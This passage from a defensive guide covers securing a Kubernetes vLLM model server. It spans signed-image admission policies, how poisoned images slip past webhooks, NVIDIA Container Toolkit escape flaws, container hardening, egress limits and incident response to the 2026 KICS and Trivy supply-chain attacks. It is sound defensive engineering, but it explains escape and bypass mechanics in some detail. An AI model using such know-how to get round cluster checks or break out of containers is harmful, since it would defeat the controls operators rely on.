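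The team could also store the weights in its registry instead of on a separate volume. The weights would then have a digest like any image, and Microsoft says the Notary Project's tools can sign AI models stored this way. Neither approach can detect a model that its developer trained to misbehave, because the developer's signature would be genuine.

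## Admitting images to the cluster and limiting what they can reach

The hypothetical team has signed its `vllm-audio` image, but a standard Kubernetes cluster doesn't check signatures. Anyone with permission to create workloads could still start an unsigned image or a cryptocurrency miner from Docker Hub. Admission control lets the team check each request before the cluster accepts it. Some poisoned images will pass even a good check, so the team also has to limit what a running container can reach.

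### From a request to a running container

Changes to a cluster go through its API server. The smallest unit it can start is a pod, a group of one or more containers that run on the same machine and share a network address. When the team releases a new version of its vLLM server, the request passes through the stages listed in support.tools' *Admission Webhooks for Security Enforcement*:

1. A deployment tool sends the new settings to the API server, which checks the tool's identity and permissions. Kubernetes then generates a second request, to create the pod.
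2. The API server sends the pod request to mutating webhooks, separate services that can change it. The team's policy tool looks up the image's tag in the registry and replaces it with the digest.
3. The API server checks the format of the result.
4. The API server sends the request to validating webhooks, which can only accept or refuse it. The policy tool fetches the signature and provenance attestation for the digest and compares them with the team's policy.
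5. If every webhook accepts, the API server stores the pod in its database, and a GPU machine pulls the image by digest. If one refuses, the pod doesn't start, and the cluster's event log gives the reason.

According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, mutating webhooks run before validating ones. A mutating webhook could add a container or change the image after the policy tool has checked the request, so the final check belongs in the validating stage, when webhooks can no longer change it.

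Refusing a pod rarely interrupts the service, because in a normal update Kubernetes keeps the old pods until the new ones are ready. A refusal does more harm after a machine fails, when the refused pod was meant to replace a lost one.

Admission control covers only requests that change something. According to iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes*, requests to read data skip it, so it can't stop an attacker with a stolen token from reading the cluster's secrets.

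### A policy for the vLLM server

The team runs its server in a namespace, a named part of the cluster with its own permissions. In plain words, its policy for that namespace is:

1. Accept images only from `registry.example/vllm-audio` and `registry.example/weights-loader`, a small image that downloads and checks the model weights.
2. Replace every tag with a digest before checking anything else.
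3. Require a signature from the repository's release workflow, run on the main branch.
4. Require signed provenance that names the company's source repository and approved build platform.
5. Apply these rules to every container in the pod and to any image it mounts as a volume.
6. Refuse pods that run as root, ask for extra privileges or mount folders from the host machine.
7. Refuse the pod if a check can't finish.

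The pipeline signs an image only after it passes the scan rule, and the policy does not also require a recent clean scan. Because new flaws appear every day, that requirement could block the replacement for a server that had just crashed, even though the same image was running an hour before. The daily rescans alert a person instead of blocking pods.

### Kyverno, policy-controller and Ratify

Kubernetes has built-in admission rules that can require every image name to start with `registry.example/` and end with a digest. They run inside the API server, so they keep working when an outside service is down. But they can't contact a registry to fetch a signature, so the team needs another tool for that.

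Kyverno is a general policy tool that can check signatures, replace image tags with digests and block containers that run as root. Sigstore's policy-controller handles only image checks. Ratify fetches and verifies signatures but relies on Gatekeeper, a separate policy tool, to admit or reject the image, so the team would have to maintain both.

| | Kyverno | policy-controller | Ratify with Gatekeeper |
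|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Cosign and Notation | Cosign | Cosign and Notation |
| Where it applies | Wherever a policy does, except some system namespaces | Only namespaces with an opt-in label | Wherever a Gatekeeper rule does |
| An image no policy mentions | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| Replacing tags with digests | On by default | Automatic | Optional extra |
| If the API server can't reach it | Refuses the pod | Refuses the pod | Accepts the pod |
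| Trial mode | "Audit", the default | "Warn", set per policy | "Dryrun" or "warn", set per rule |

These are the usual defaults. They can change between versions, so the team should read the settings actually installed in its cluster.

Kyverno, Ratify and policy-controller can all check the team's keyless Cosign signature. Kyverno is a reasonable choice because the policy also covers root and host folders, but the team has to switch it from "Audit" to "Enforce" and write a rule that refuses repositories outside the list. A company that already runs Gatekeeper or signs with Notation has more reason to choose Ratify. A policy-controller policy can name several signers but needs a valid signature from only one, so adding a backup key makes the policy looser. A team that wants to require two signatures has to write two policies.

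### How images get past the check

Each webhook's `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens when the API server can't reach the webhook or gets no answer in time. With `Ignore`, the pod goes ahead unchecked. With `Fail`, the API server refuses it. This is safer, but *Admission Controllers and Webhooks* warns that a misconfigured webhook can then stop important parts of the cluster from restarting. An older Kubernetes feature, ImagePolicyWebhook, has a similar switch called `defaultAllow`. The sample settings in DZone's *Kubernetes Image Policy Webhook Explained* turn it off, so the API server blocks the image if the check can't be completed.

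The API server waits ten seconds for a webhook by default and thirty at most, and a slow registry can use up that time. The team sets the webhook's failure policy to "Fail" for its own namespace and runs several copies of the policy tool on different machines. It exempts the tool's own namespace so that the tool can restart after an outage, and lets very few people create pods there.

Administrators often exempt other system namespaces too. On a GPU cluster, the riskiest exemption is for the namespace of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs and updates GPU software on the machines. Its containers have wide privileges on every GPU machine, so a poisoned image there could compromise the machine without having to break out of its container. The team should give this namespace its own rule instead of an exemption, allowing only images from NVIDIA's repositories that have an approved digest and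 NVIDIA's signature.

An administrator can also remove the check. Webhook configurations are ordinary objects in the cluster, and *Admission Controllers* notes that people can update or delete them without restarting the API server. The team should limit who can do this and send an alert whenever a configuration changes. Someone with root access to a machine can also bypass the webhooks by putting a pod description in a folder from which the machine's Kubernetes agent starts pods directly.

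Helper containers are easier to overlook. A pod can have init containers, which run before the main program, and temporary debugging containers, which an administrator adds later. Kubernetes lists each kind in a separate field, so a custom rule that reads only the main container list will miss them. For the vLLM server, such a rule could fail to check the container that downloads the weights and holds the Hugging Face token.

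If a pod names an image by a version tag and the machine already stores an image with that tag, the machine normally uses the stored copy without contacting the registry. The policy tool could therefore check a clean image in the registry while the machine starts an older, poisoned one with the same tag. Replacing the tag with a digest prevents this, because the machine then has to use exactly the content that the tool checked. The digest doesn't help with pods that are already running. Kubernetes checks a pod when it is created, so a container that crashes and restarts in the same pod doesn't go through admission again, even if the team has since tightened the policy.

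Teams usually start a new policy in a trial mode that records violations but still admits the pods. This is sensible for a week or two, so they can find out which harmless images the policy would block. But if they forget to end the trial, it looks much like a working policy, because the tool still runs and produces reports.

A daily test can catch most of these mistakes. The team keeps a harmless unsigned image in an approved repository and asks the cluster to accept it:

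```
kubectl create --dry-run=server -n vllm -f unsigned-test.yaml
```

The option `--dry-run=server` sends the request through admission without starting the pod. The test pod meets every rule except the signature requirement, and the script checks the response for the signature error. Otherwise, a refusal for an unrelated reason, such as running as root, could hide a broken signature check.

### Weights, code and models that arrive separately

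The admission check doesn't cover the weights the server downloads, the Python files that may come with them, or any packages a container installs when it starts.

The team moves the download into a separate job, `weights-loader`, which fetches one exact revision of the model, compares the files with the approved hashes and writes them to the storage volume. The vLLM server then mounts the volume read-only and runs in offline mode, so it no longer needs the Hugging Face token or an internet connection. If vLLM supports the model without extra code, the team also removes `--trust-remote-code`. Otherwise, somebody has to review the Python files in that revision.

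Older PyTorch weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a description of them, but Python files next to the weights can still be unsafe.

In a 2023 blog post, the security researcher 5stars217 described how an intruder or a supply-chain attacker could deploy a malicious model through KServe, a tool for serving models on Kubernetes. The attacker puts the model in a container image, pushes the image to the company's registry and writes a short KServe file that deploys it. The model still gives its normal predictions, so it would pass an accuracy test. The post describes a technique for security testers and doesn't report a real attack. It recommends letting only certain staff bring in models from the web, through an internal registry, and blocking the service's traffic to and from the public internet.

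If the team packages the weights as an image, the admission policy can check them too, but the risk depends on how the cluster opens the image. KServe's "modelcar" method starts the model image as a helper container next to the server, so a malicious program in it can run. Kubernetes image volumes, introduced in version 1.31, only mount the image's files as a read-only folder and prevent programs there from starting directly, but a Python interpreter in the server can still run a `.py` file from that folder. The reference to the mounted image is in the pod's list of volumes, so a policy that checks only containers will miss it.

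Large images start slowly, so teams may be tempted to skip checks when demand rises suddenly and expensive GPUs sit idle. NVIDIA's 9.46 GB vLLM image takes about 76 seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second, before the machine has unpacked it or loaded any weights. Exempting the GPU namespace from checks would save very little time, because a signature check reads the manifest, signature and certificate, which normally total a few kilobytes. Scanning takes minutes, but the pipeline finishes it before deployment. The team can save more time by copying approved images to the GPU machines in advance and keeping the verified weights on a fast local disk.

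### How a malicious image could take over a GPU host

A container normally can't use a GPU by itself. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program on the host machine, gives the container access to the GPU and adds the driver's libraries to its file system. It does this with high privileges during container setup, before all the usual restrictions apply. It also reads files and settings from the image. If the toolkit has a flaw, a malicious image may be able to control the host before the image's start command has run.

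The cloud-security company Wiz found such a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. The toolkit first looked for CUDA library files in a folder of the image and then mounted them. A malicious image could change the folder between the two steps, so that the toolkit mounted the host's entire file system. Wiz could read the host's files but not write to them. It then used Docker's control socket, which the read-only restriction doesn't cover, to start a second container with full privileges. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases the researchers could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by multiple customers.

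NVIDIA first patched the toolkit in version 1.16.2, and Wiz (2024) reports that AWS updated its GPU machine images for Kubernetes to match. That patch was incomplete, so NVIDIA gave the remaining flaw its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed both flaws in version 1.17.4. A February 2025 alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists the matching versions of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on many clusters.

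The next serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler to exploit. The toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host, and one of them inherited environment variables from the image. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to missing restrictions on those variables. On Linux, an environment variable can make a program load an additional library, so an image could make the hook load a malicious library from the image's own files and run it as root on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a three-line build file was enough to do this.

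Child images inherit environment variables, so an attacker who poisoned the vLLM image in this way would also have reached the invented team's image, even if the team had changed the start command or the user account. A reviewer can look for variables that preload libraries in an image's configuration. Some legitimate images use one to load a faster memory allocator, so the reviewer has to check which file the variable names.

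| Flaw | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | Toolkit 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | Toolkit 1.17.4, Operator 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 25.3.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8, Operator 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | Toolkit 1.19.1 and a later Operator |

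The Operator versions for CVE-2025-23266 come from NVIDIA's entry in the public record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* reproduces. Wiz also lists 25.3.1 as affected, but its instructions for older Operators apply only to versions before 25.3.1. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025) reports that Toolkit 1.17.8 also fixed CVE-2025-23267, a less severe flaw in another hook.

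The newest of the four is another race between checking a file and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its publication to 1 July 2026 and gives it a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the only practical remedy is to update. Amazon Linux users did not get a repaired package until 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). During those 19 days, the safest option on Amazon Linux machines was not to run any new images from outside.

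A newer way of attaching GPUs, the Container Device Interface (CDI), avoids the code behind CVE-2024-0132. But toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were open to CVE-2025-23266 only in CDI mode, so switching to CDI can't replace updating. Administrators could work around CVE-2025-23266 by turning off the faulty hook, but Tenable's check would still report those machines because it reads only the version number.

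Image scans won't find any of these flaws because the toolkit is on the host, so the team has to check the toolkit and Operator versions on every GPU machine. Wiz recommends starting with machines that run public or untrusted images, whether or not they are reachable from the internet, since the attack arrives in the image.

### Limits on the running container

Suppose a poisoned `vllm-audio` image has passed every check and the host is fully patched. The settings below, part of the pod's description, reduce what the malicious code can do:

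```
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 10001
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: vllm
    image: registry.example/vllm-audio@sha256:DIGEST
    env:
    - {name: HOME, value: /cache}
    - {name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE, value: "1"}
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
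      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: weights, mountPath: /models, readOnly: true}
    - {name: cache, mountPath: /cache}
    - {name: tmp, mountPath: /tmp}
```

The server runs as an ordinary user, which makes many attacks on the host harder. This would have hindered the second step of Wiz's first attack, because an ordinary user normally can't use Docker's control socket, but it would not have stopped CVE-2025-23266, where the malicious library ran inside a hook that was already running as root. The official vLLM image is set up to run as root, so the team adds an ordinary account to its build file and tests the result. They give the account a name because some Python libraries fail without one.

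The read-only file system prevents malware from replacing programs in the container, and the read-only mount on `/models` prevents the server from changing the weights. vLLM still needs somewhere to write, because it compiles GPU code while it runs. It uses the `cache` and `tmp` volumes, which Kubernetes deletes with the pod. Keeping the cache would speed up the next start, but malware could leave altered GPU code there for the next server to load.

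No pod in this namespace may mount the control socket of Docker or of the container runtime Kubernetes uses. The team builds and scans images on separate machines.

vLLM doesn't use the Kubernetes token, so the first setting keeps it out of the container. The Hugging Face token is now in the loading job, which needs only a read-only token for one model. If the server needs a key to recognise its users, a separate gateway in front of vLLM can check the key and remove it before passing the request on. A malicious library in the server process can still read the prompts, so the remaining defence is to stop it from sending them out.

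### Outbound traffic

With the weights already on the volume, a server on a single machine has no need to open connections. This network policy blocks all of them:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: vllm-no-outbound
  namespace: vllm
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: vllm}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress: []
```

The server can still answer requests, because replies use connections that clients have opened. A model spread over several machines would need an extra rule for traffic between its own pods. Some clusters' network software doesn't enforce network policies, so the team should test the policy by trying to connect from a container to an outside address and to the internal address that hands out cloud credentials. Even if all outbound connections are blocked, malware could hide data in the model's answers, though the attacker would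 then need a way to read them.

Tsoukaladelis and colleagues have the best evidence on whether other containers can work under such a rule. They collected about 200,000 Docker Hub images and built a system called DockerGym to start each one on its own isolated network and record its traffic. The first runs used the same default options for every image. In others, they used a language model to generate start-up options from the image's documentation. In some runs, they also scanned the container's ports or visited its web pages to provoke more activity.

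In the basic run, 173,683 images gave comparable results. Of these, 23,189 (13.4%) sent traffic to the internet, and 10,188 (5.9%) looked up public domain names. The most common destination was npmjs.org, which distributes JavaScript packages, followed by the download and update servers of Jenkins, a build tool. GitHub was fourth, and 6.3% of the images that looked up a public domain name contacted it.

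The other 87% made no internet connection, so blocking outbound traffic by default would probably break few images at start-up. But the true share with remote dependencies is likely to be higher. DockerGym monitored each container for two minutes, a limit the researchers chose after observing 50 images for longer, and did so without normal user activity. Some images also failed to start properly without the right options. The results are weak evidence about model servers in particular, since half the sampled images had about 100 pulls or fewer, and a vLLM container would barely start without a GPU or a model.

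Loose exceptions to network restrictions are risky because of where some images connect. Of the domain names the images looked up, 30% were not among the million most popular websites. In the basic run, 82 images looked up domains that anyone could have registered, some because the owner had let them expire and others because the image's publisher had used an invented name as a default. The researchers registered four of these domains, which three images used. Over two months, 311 different hosts contacted their servers, not counting web crawlers and other scanners. An attacker who controlled the domains could have sent data back to those hosts. Another 1,244 images used unencrypted HTTP, and most of the compressed files that images fetched this way contained programs, which someone on the network path could replace.

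Pinning the image to a digest gives no protection here, so for containers that do need the internet, such as `weights-loader`, the team should allow only specific destinations and check the hash of every download. Standard Kubernetes policies work with network addresses and can't filter by domain, so this requires a proxy or network software that can. The list of allowed destinations should be short and shouldn't include all of GitHub, which the Trivy malware used as its fallback route. The team should also limit name lookups, since malware can hide stolen data in the names it looks up.

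### Virtual machines and sandboxes

All containers on a machine share its Linux kernel, so one flaw in the kernel, the GPU driver or the toolkit can expose every container there. Wiz advises companies that run software from several customers to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) gives the same advice and also suggests gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most of the requests a container would otherwise send to the kernel.

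Neither barrier is perfect. CVE-2024-0132 also worked against gVisor, because the toolkit mounted the host's files into the sandbox from outside. On some systems, the second step, through Docker's socket, needed changes. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) described a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in sandboxes run by the hosting company Vercel. Using the flaw to run code on the host worked only in laboratory tests.

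A recent attack on the South Korean provider NHN Cloud involved both kinds of barrier. The company announced on 6 December 2026 that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into containers and install malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026). They also compromised a hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines. NHN Cloud hasn't said which flaws the attackers used or whether a malicious image played any part. *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company says nobody stole data, while ThreatRoundup says only that no theft of personal data has been confirmed.

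GPU drivers therefore need updates as urgently as the toolkit does. In May 2026, OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for US researchers, told administrators to start by updating shared GPU machines and those running outsiders' programs. A driver update may require a reboot, so the team needs enough spare GPUs to take one machine out of service at a time.

For GPU work, a virtual machine usually gets direct control of a whole GPU, so calculations run at close to normal speed. The main drawbacks are that each virtual machine takes longer to start, reserves its own memory and needs its own copy of the driver. Small workloads also can't easily share a GPU unless the hardware supports partitioning or the company pays for NVIDIA's sharing software. gVisor starts faster and needs no separate driver, but it supports only certain driver versions and GPU functions, so a new vLLM feature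 may fail in it. Since the slowdown depends on the model and the hardware, a team considering either option should measure start-up time and tokens per second with its own model.

The invented team runs one model for its own company, so a virtual machine for each container would be hard to justify. It can get much of the benefit by reserving its GPU machines for the vLLM server and running databases, build jobs and other teams' programs on other machines. An attacker who escaped the container would still control the host, the weights and the prompts passing through it, but would find few other credentials there. If the company later lets outsiders upload their own images or models, each customer's work should run in a separate virtual machine, and no two customers should share a GPU.

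## Responding when an image in use turns out to be poisoned

On 22 April 2026, attackers logged in to Docker Hub with credentials stolen from Checkmarx and poisoned KICS, the company's scanner for configuration files. They pointed five existing tags, including "latest" and `v2.1.20`, to malicious images and added two tags for a version 2.1.21 that Checkmarx had never released. The malicious scanner still worked, but also encrypted its results and sent them to the attackers. The security company Socket found that the scanner could produce an uncensored report, according to The Hacker News (2026). Such reports often contain passwords and details of a company's network.

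Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that attackers pushed the poisoned KICS image at about 12:35 UTC. Docker was monitoring the repository, and the new image triggered a review within about half an hour. The reviewers found no matching release in Checkmarx's source code, and the image's provenance named an unfamiliar source repository created only the day before. Docker then quarantined the KICS repository. Attackers could easily omit or forge an unsigned provenance record, so this clue may be missing in a future attack.

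Docker runs the registry and sells services for its hardened images, which it promotes in the same post. Its half-hour figure is still credible because Checkmarx (2026) gives almost the same interval. The claim that hardened images resist this kind of attack is plausible, but the incident didn't test it.

A longer figure comes from WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, the summary of a conference talk by a Cloudflare engineer. Checkmarx's timeline suggests that the 83 minutes belong to a different attack on the same day:

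| 22 April, UTC | Malicious item available | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 12:31–12:59 | KICS images on Docker Hub | 28 minutes |
| 13:06–17:48 | Checkmarx extensions in Microsoft's code editor marketplace | 4 hours 42 minutes |
| 14:17–15:41 | Checkmarx's GitHub Action | 83 minutes |
| 21:57–23:30 | Bitwarden's command-line tool on npm | 93 minutes |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) also gives the 83-minute window for the Docker images, while Wiz (2026) reports that they were offline by about 18:20. Checkmarx's figure of 28 minutes is the most likely, since it fits Docker's account. An investigator should still check every pull from 12:31 to 18:20, and search for the digests regardless of date.

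The first event in the table led to the last. SANS reports that an automatic update pulled the malicious KICS image into the build pipeline of Bitwarden, a password manager company. That evening, attackers published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line tool, which people downloaded about 334 times before its removal. According to Checkmarx's timeline, the malicious KICS images had been removed from Docker Hub nine hours before the tool was published.

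### Isolating the running servers

Suppose the vLLM project announces that attackers poisoned a release the team approved three weeks ago. The release passed the seven-day wait, and the team built `vllm-audio` on it. The cluster has been running that image for two weeks. The announcement lists the digests of the poisoned images.

The team already knows where one affected image is running, so it isolates those servers before it searches for other copies:

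1. Block the bad digests in the admission policy, including the digest of the team's own `vllm-audio` image.
2. Create a network policy that blocks all traffic to and from pods labelled `quarantine=true`.
3. Add that label to the vLLM pods.
4. Remove their `app=vllm` label, so that they stop receiving requests.
5. Point the deployment to an older clean image, or leave the service off.

```
kubectl apply -f quarantine-policy.yaml
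kubectl label pod POD -n vllm quarantine=true
kubectl label pod POD -n vllm app-
```

The order of these steps matters. The team's pipeline signed the poisoned image, so the image would still pass the signature check, and without the block in step 1, Kubernetes would replace each isolated pod with another poisoned one. The team's existing ban on outbound traffic applies only to pods labelled `app=vllm`, so removing that label first would give the malware internet access. Changing the deployment before relabelling the pods would make Kubernetes delete them and the evidence they contain.

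Some network software doesn't close existing connections when a policy changes, so the team has to check that they have closed. The team then saves the pods' logs, their settings and the contents of their `cache` and `tmp` volumes. It also puts one copy of the poisoned image in storage that no cluster or build machine can reach. Someone with the right skills can copy the server's memory, but that copy will contain users' prompts and needs the same protection as the prompts.

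If the team can't cut the network within minutes, it should delete the pods and accept the loss of evidence.

### Finding every copy

The announcement's list of digests may be incomplete. For KICS, Docker published nine digests, and Checkmarx published fifteen, including Docker's nine. Checkmarx printed only the first 13 characters of each, so a search for complete digests would miss the six that Docker left out. Some of Docker's digests identify an index and others identify an image for one type of processor, and a machine may have recorded either.

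For running containers, Kubernetes keeps the digest in each pod's status. This command lists them with their machines:

```
kubectl get pods -A -o json | jq -r '.items[] | . as $p
  | (.status.initContainerStatuses, .status.containerStatuses,
     .status.ephemeralContainerStatuses) | .[]?
  | [$p.spec.nodeName, $p.metadata.name, .imageID] | @tsv'
```

A list of the cluster's current pods doesn't include deleted ones. The registry's pull logs can cover those, and also show which developers downloaded the image to a laptop.

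Pulling a clean image doesn't remove the bad one. The pull stores the new content under its own digest and moves the local tag to it, while the old content stays on the disk without a tag. Containers that are already running continue to use the old image, and a build or pod that requests the old digest gets it from the disk without contacting the registry. Checkmarx told some customers they didn't need to act if they hadn't pulled KICS from Docker Hub during the 28 minutes. That advice is too narrow for a company with a pull-through cache, because the cache could have fetched the image in those minutes and served it for weeks.

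The team therefore has to clean each place separately:

| Place | What may remain | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Private registry and mirror | The base and every image built on it | Block pulls, delete the manifests, then run the registry's clean-up of unused layers |
| Pull-through cache | The base, under its tag or digest | Delete the entry and block the digest |
| Build machines and shared build cache | Layers from builds that used the base | Delete the whole cache |
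| GPU machines | Running images and copies stored in advance | Remove the image, or reinstall the machine |
| Laptops and test machines | Images from tests and debugging | Remove the image and check whether anyone ran it |

Deleting a tag usually leaves the image available by digest, and deleting the manifest may leave its layers in storage. The GPU machines need particular attention because the team copies large images to them in advance. Kubernetes normally deletes unused images only when a disk is filling up, so a poisoned one could stay on a large disk for months.

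### Finding images built on the poisoned one

A search for the base's digest won't find the images built on it, but a search for its layers will. The team compares the poisoned image with the last clean one, writes the hashes of the layers that differ into a file, and checks every image in its registry against that file:

```
skopeo inspect --config \
    docker://registry.example/REPOSITORY@sha256:DIGEST \
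    | jq -r '.rootfs.diff_ids[]' | grep -F -f bad-layers.txt
```

The command reads the hashes of the uncompressed layers from the image's configuration, because the digests in the manifest are of the compressed layers and can change if a tool recompresses a layer while copying it. The file should leave out layers that are also in the clean image, or the search will report every image built on the same Ubuntu base image.

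This method misses an image whose build merged its layers or copied a single program out of the poisoned base. Provenance records can help because they may list the other images a build used. If the poison is a package with a known name and version, the team can search its stored SBOMs instead.

Docker's *Security that moves fast* (2025) describes such a search during Shai Hulud 2.0, an attack on JavaScript packages in November 2025. Docker checked the list of malicious packages against the SBOMs of its own hardened images and its customers' images, and sent alerts within hours. It found nothing in its own images and doesn't report how many customers were affected. Docker sells the search tool, so this isn't independent evidence of how well the tool works. But looking up a package name in a stored list is simple enough for a team to do itself.

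The malware in that attack ran while the package was being installed, so a match in an SBOM means the build machine probably ran it too. The team then has to review everything else that machine built, even images that don't contain the package. A poisoned scanner such as KICS leaves no layer in the images it scans, so the team can trace its effects only by listing what the pipeline published after running it.

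### Revoking credentials together

On 23 March, Checkmarx discovered that attackers had entered its GitHub repositories through the Trivy compromise, and it replaced the credentials it thought they had seen. A month later the attackers published the KICS images. Checkmarx attributes this to cached credentials. On 9 May they used access from the March attack to publish a malicious plugin for the build tool Jenkins, and the plugin stayed available for more than 31 hours. In *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, McCarthy (2026) says the root cause was credentials that Checkmarx never fully revoked.

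Mandiant, which investigated the attack, found no sign of the attackers in Checkmarx's systems after 22 April. By May they no longer needed access to those systems, because a stolen publishing token works from anywhere until its owner cancels it.

Partial replacement can also expose the new credentials. If an attacker has both a registry token and an administrator's token for the company's secrets store, and the team replaces the registry token first, the attacker can use the administrator's token to read the new one. Aqua Security's slow replacement after the first Trivy break-in left a similar opening. Docker therefore advises revoking all the credentials at once before issuing new ones. This causes an outage, but an internal transcription service can be off for an afternoon.

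The team works from a computer that never ran the image. It lists every credential the malicious code could have reached, revokes them all, looks for accounts or keys the attacker may have added, and then creates new credentials. Creating a new token often leaves the old one valid, so the team should test that the old credentials no longer work.

In this deployment, the vLLM container had no Hugging Face or Kubernetes token, so the list of possibly exposed credentials for the running server is short. The build is a bigger problem because the `fetch` stage of the team's build file starts from the vLLM base and uses its shell and Python to download packages. During that step, a poisoned base could have read the password for the company's package index and sent it out over the network. If the team also built `weights-loader` on the vLLM image, the Hugging Face token goes on the list.

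The list is longer on ordinary computers. Aqua Security reports that the script in the poisoned Trivy GitHub Action searched more than 50 places on companies' own build machines for data including SSH keys, database passwords and command history. SANS reports that the malicious Bitwarden tool also took the settings files of AI tools, which may contain keys for model providers.

### When the whole machine is lost

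Checkmarx tells customers to treat any match with a bad KICS digest as a possible compromise of the host that pulled the image. That is sensible for a build machine, which usually pulls a scanner to run it. A GPU machine that stored a poisoned image but never started it normally only needs the image removed.

If the container did run, the team should treat the whole machine as lost in any of these cases:

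- The container had the control socket of Docker or another container runtime.
- It ran with extra privileges or could write to folders on the host.
- The GPU driver, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit or the kernel had a known escape flaw at any time while the image was running.
- The host shows unexplained programs, accounts or scheduled jobs.
- Someone ran the malicious program directly on the machine, outside a container.

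The Trivy attack shows why the last case is serious. On machines other than GitHub's build runners, the malicious program installed a small downloader that restarted whenever the user logged in. It waited five minutes, then regularly checked an internet address for further instructions. Researchers found that the address pointed to a joke music video on 20 March, but by 22 March it was supplying a real payload. A developer who had deleted Trivy between those dates would still have had the downloader.

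Aqua tells users to remove the downloader's files. Reinstalling the machine is safer, because the downloader may have fetched programs that nobody has listed. For a GPU machine, the team wipes the disk, installs the operating system from a trusted copy and gives the machine a new identity in the cluster. The team also has to revoke the credentials of every other pod that ran on the machine, since an attacker who controls the host can read them all.

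If there is no sign of a container escape, reinstalling the machines is a judgement call. The hypothetical team's image ran for two weeks, and reinstalling a GPU machine takes perhaps an hour or two. Unless spare GPUs are very scarce, the team should reinstall every machine that ran the image.

### Checking traffic, weights and prompts

A vulnerability scan can't show whether malware ran or what it took, so the team has to use logs. For KICS, Docker listed the domain that received the data, `audit.checkmarx.cx`, and the label the malware attached to its requests, "KICS-Telemetry/2.0". A log of domain lookups would show the domain, but only a proxy that decrypts traffic would record the label, because it is sent inside the encrypted connection.

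The team should also search its GitHub accounts for unexpected repositories like `tpcp-docs`, a public repository that the Trivy malware created as a fallback. It has to check that its network logs go back to the day the image first started. Standard Kubernetes network policies don't record blocked connections, but some network software can. The team could use a record of blocked attempts to learn that the malware ran and where it tried to send data.

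The model server needs some checks that an ordinary web server doesn't:

- **Weights.** The server could only read the volume, so it shouldn't have been able to change the model. If the host is lost, that protection no longer counts. The team deletes the weights and downloads the approved revision again, which is simpler than proving that nothing changed.
- **Compiled GPU code.** The team keeps one copy of the old server's cache as evidence and lets the new server compile its own code.
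- **Prompts and answers.** The malware could read every prompt from the server's first start until its isolation. If vLLM or the gateway in front of it logged prompts, anyone who stole access to the logging system could read older ones too.
- **Model-provider keys.** A gateway may send some requests to a commercial model when the GPUs are busy. If the malware could reach the gateway's key, the team revokes it, even if it looks unused, and checks the provider's bill.

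If outbound traffic was blocked the whole time and the host was not compromised, the prompts probably did not reach the attacker. Otherwise, the team should assume they did, tell users the exact dates of the exposure, and ask them to replace any password or access key they pasted into the model. Malicious code in the server could also have changed the model's answers, so staff should recheck important transcripts from those two weeks.

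### Rebuilding from a clean digest

Docker restored the KICS repository to its last known good image, from 3 March. The hypothetical team likewise reverts to the digest of the vLLM base image it used before the poisoned release. It also checks when the attackers first got into the publisher's systems, because an earlier release could be poisoned too. If the date is uncertain, it chooses an older image or one from another publisher.

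The team builds the replacement image on a newly installed machine with an empty cache and the new credentials. It reviews the lock file for changes made since the attack began, then runs the usual scans and signs the result. Before letting users back in, the team tries to start the poisoned image with `--dry-run=server` and confirms that the cluster rejects it.

The older base may contain known flaws that the poisoned release had fixed, but returning to the newest release while the publisher is still investigating would be riskier because the attackers could come back, as Checkmarx's did twice.

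### Who has to report the incident

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), nearly five months after the KICS attack.

The duties fall on manufacturers, including companies that put their own name on a product someone else built. They must report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts an incident as severe if it has put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, or could do so. A poisoned image from a software vendor would fit that description. The theft of a token that could be used to push such an image may fit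 it too, even if the thief never used the token.

The same event can fall under several laws, whose deadlines the law firm Addleshaw Goddard compares:

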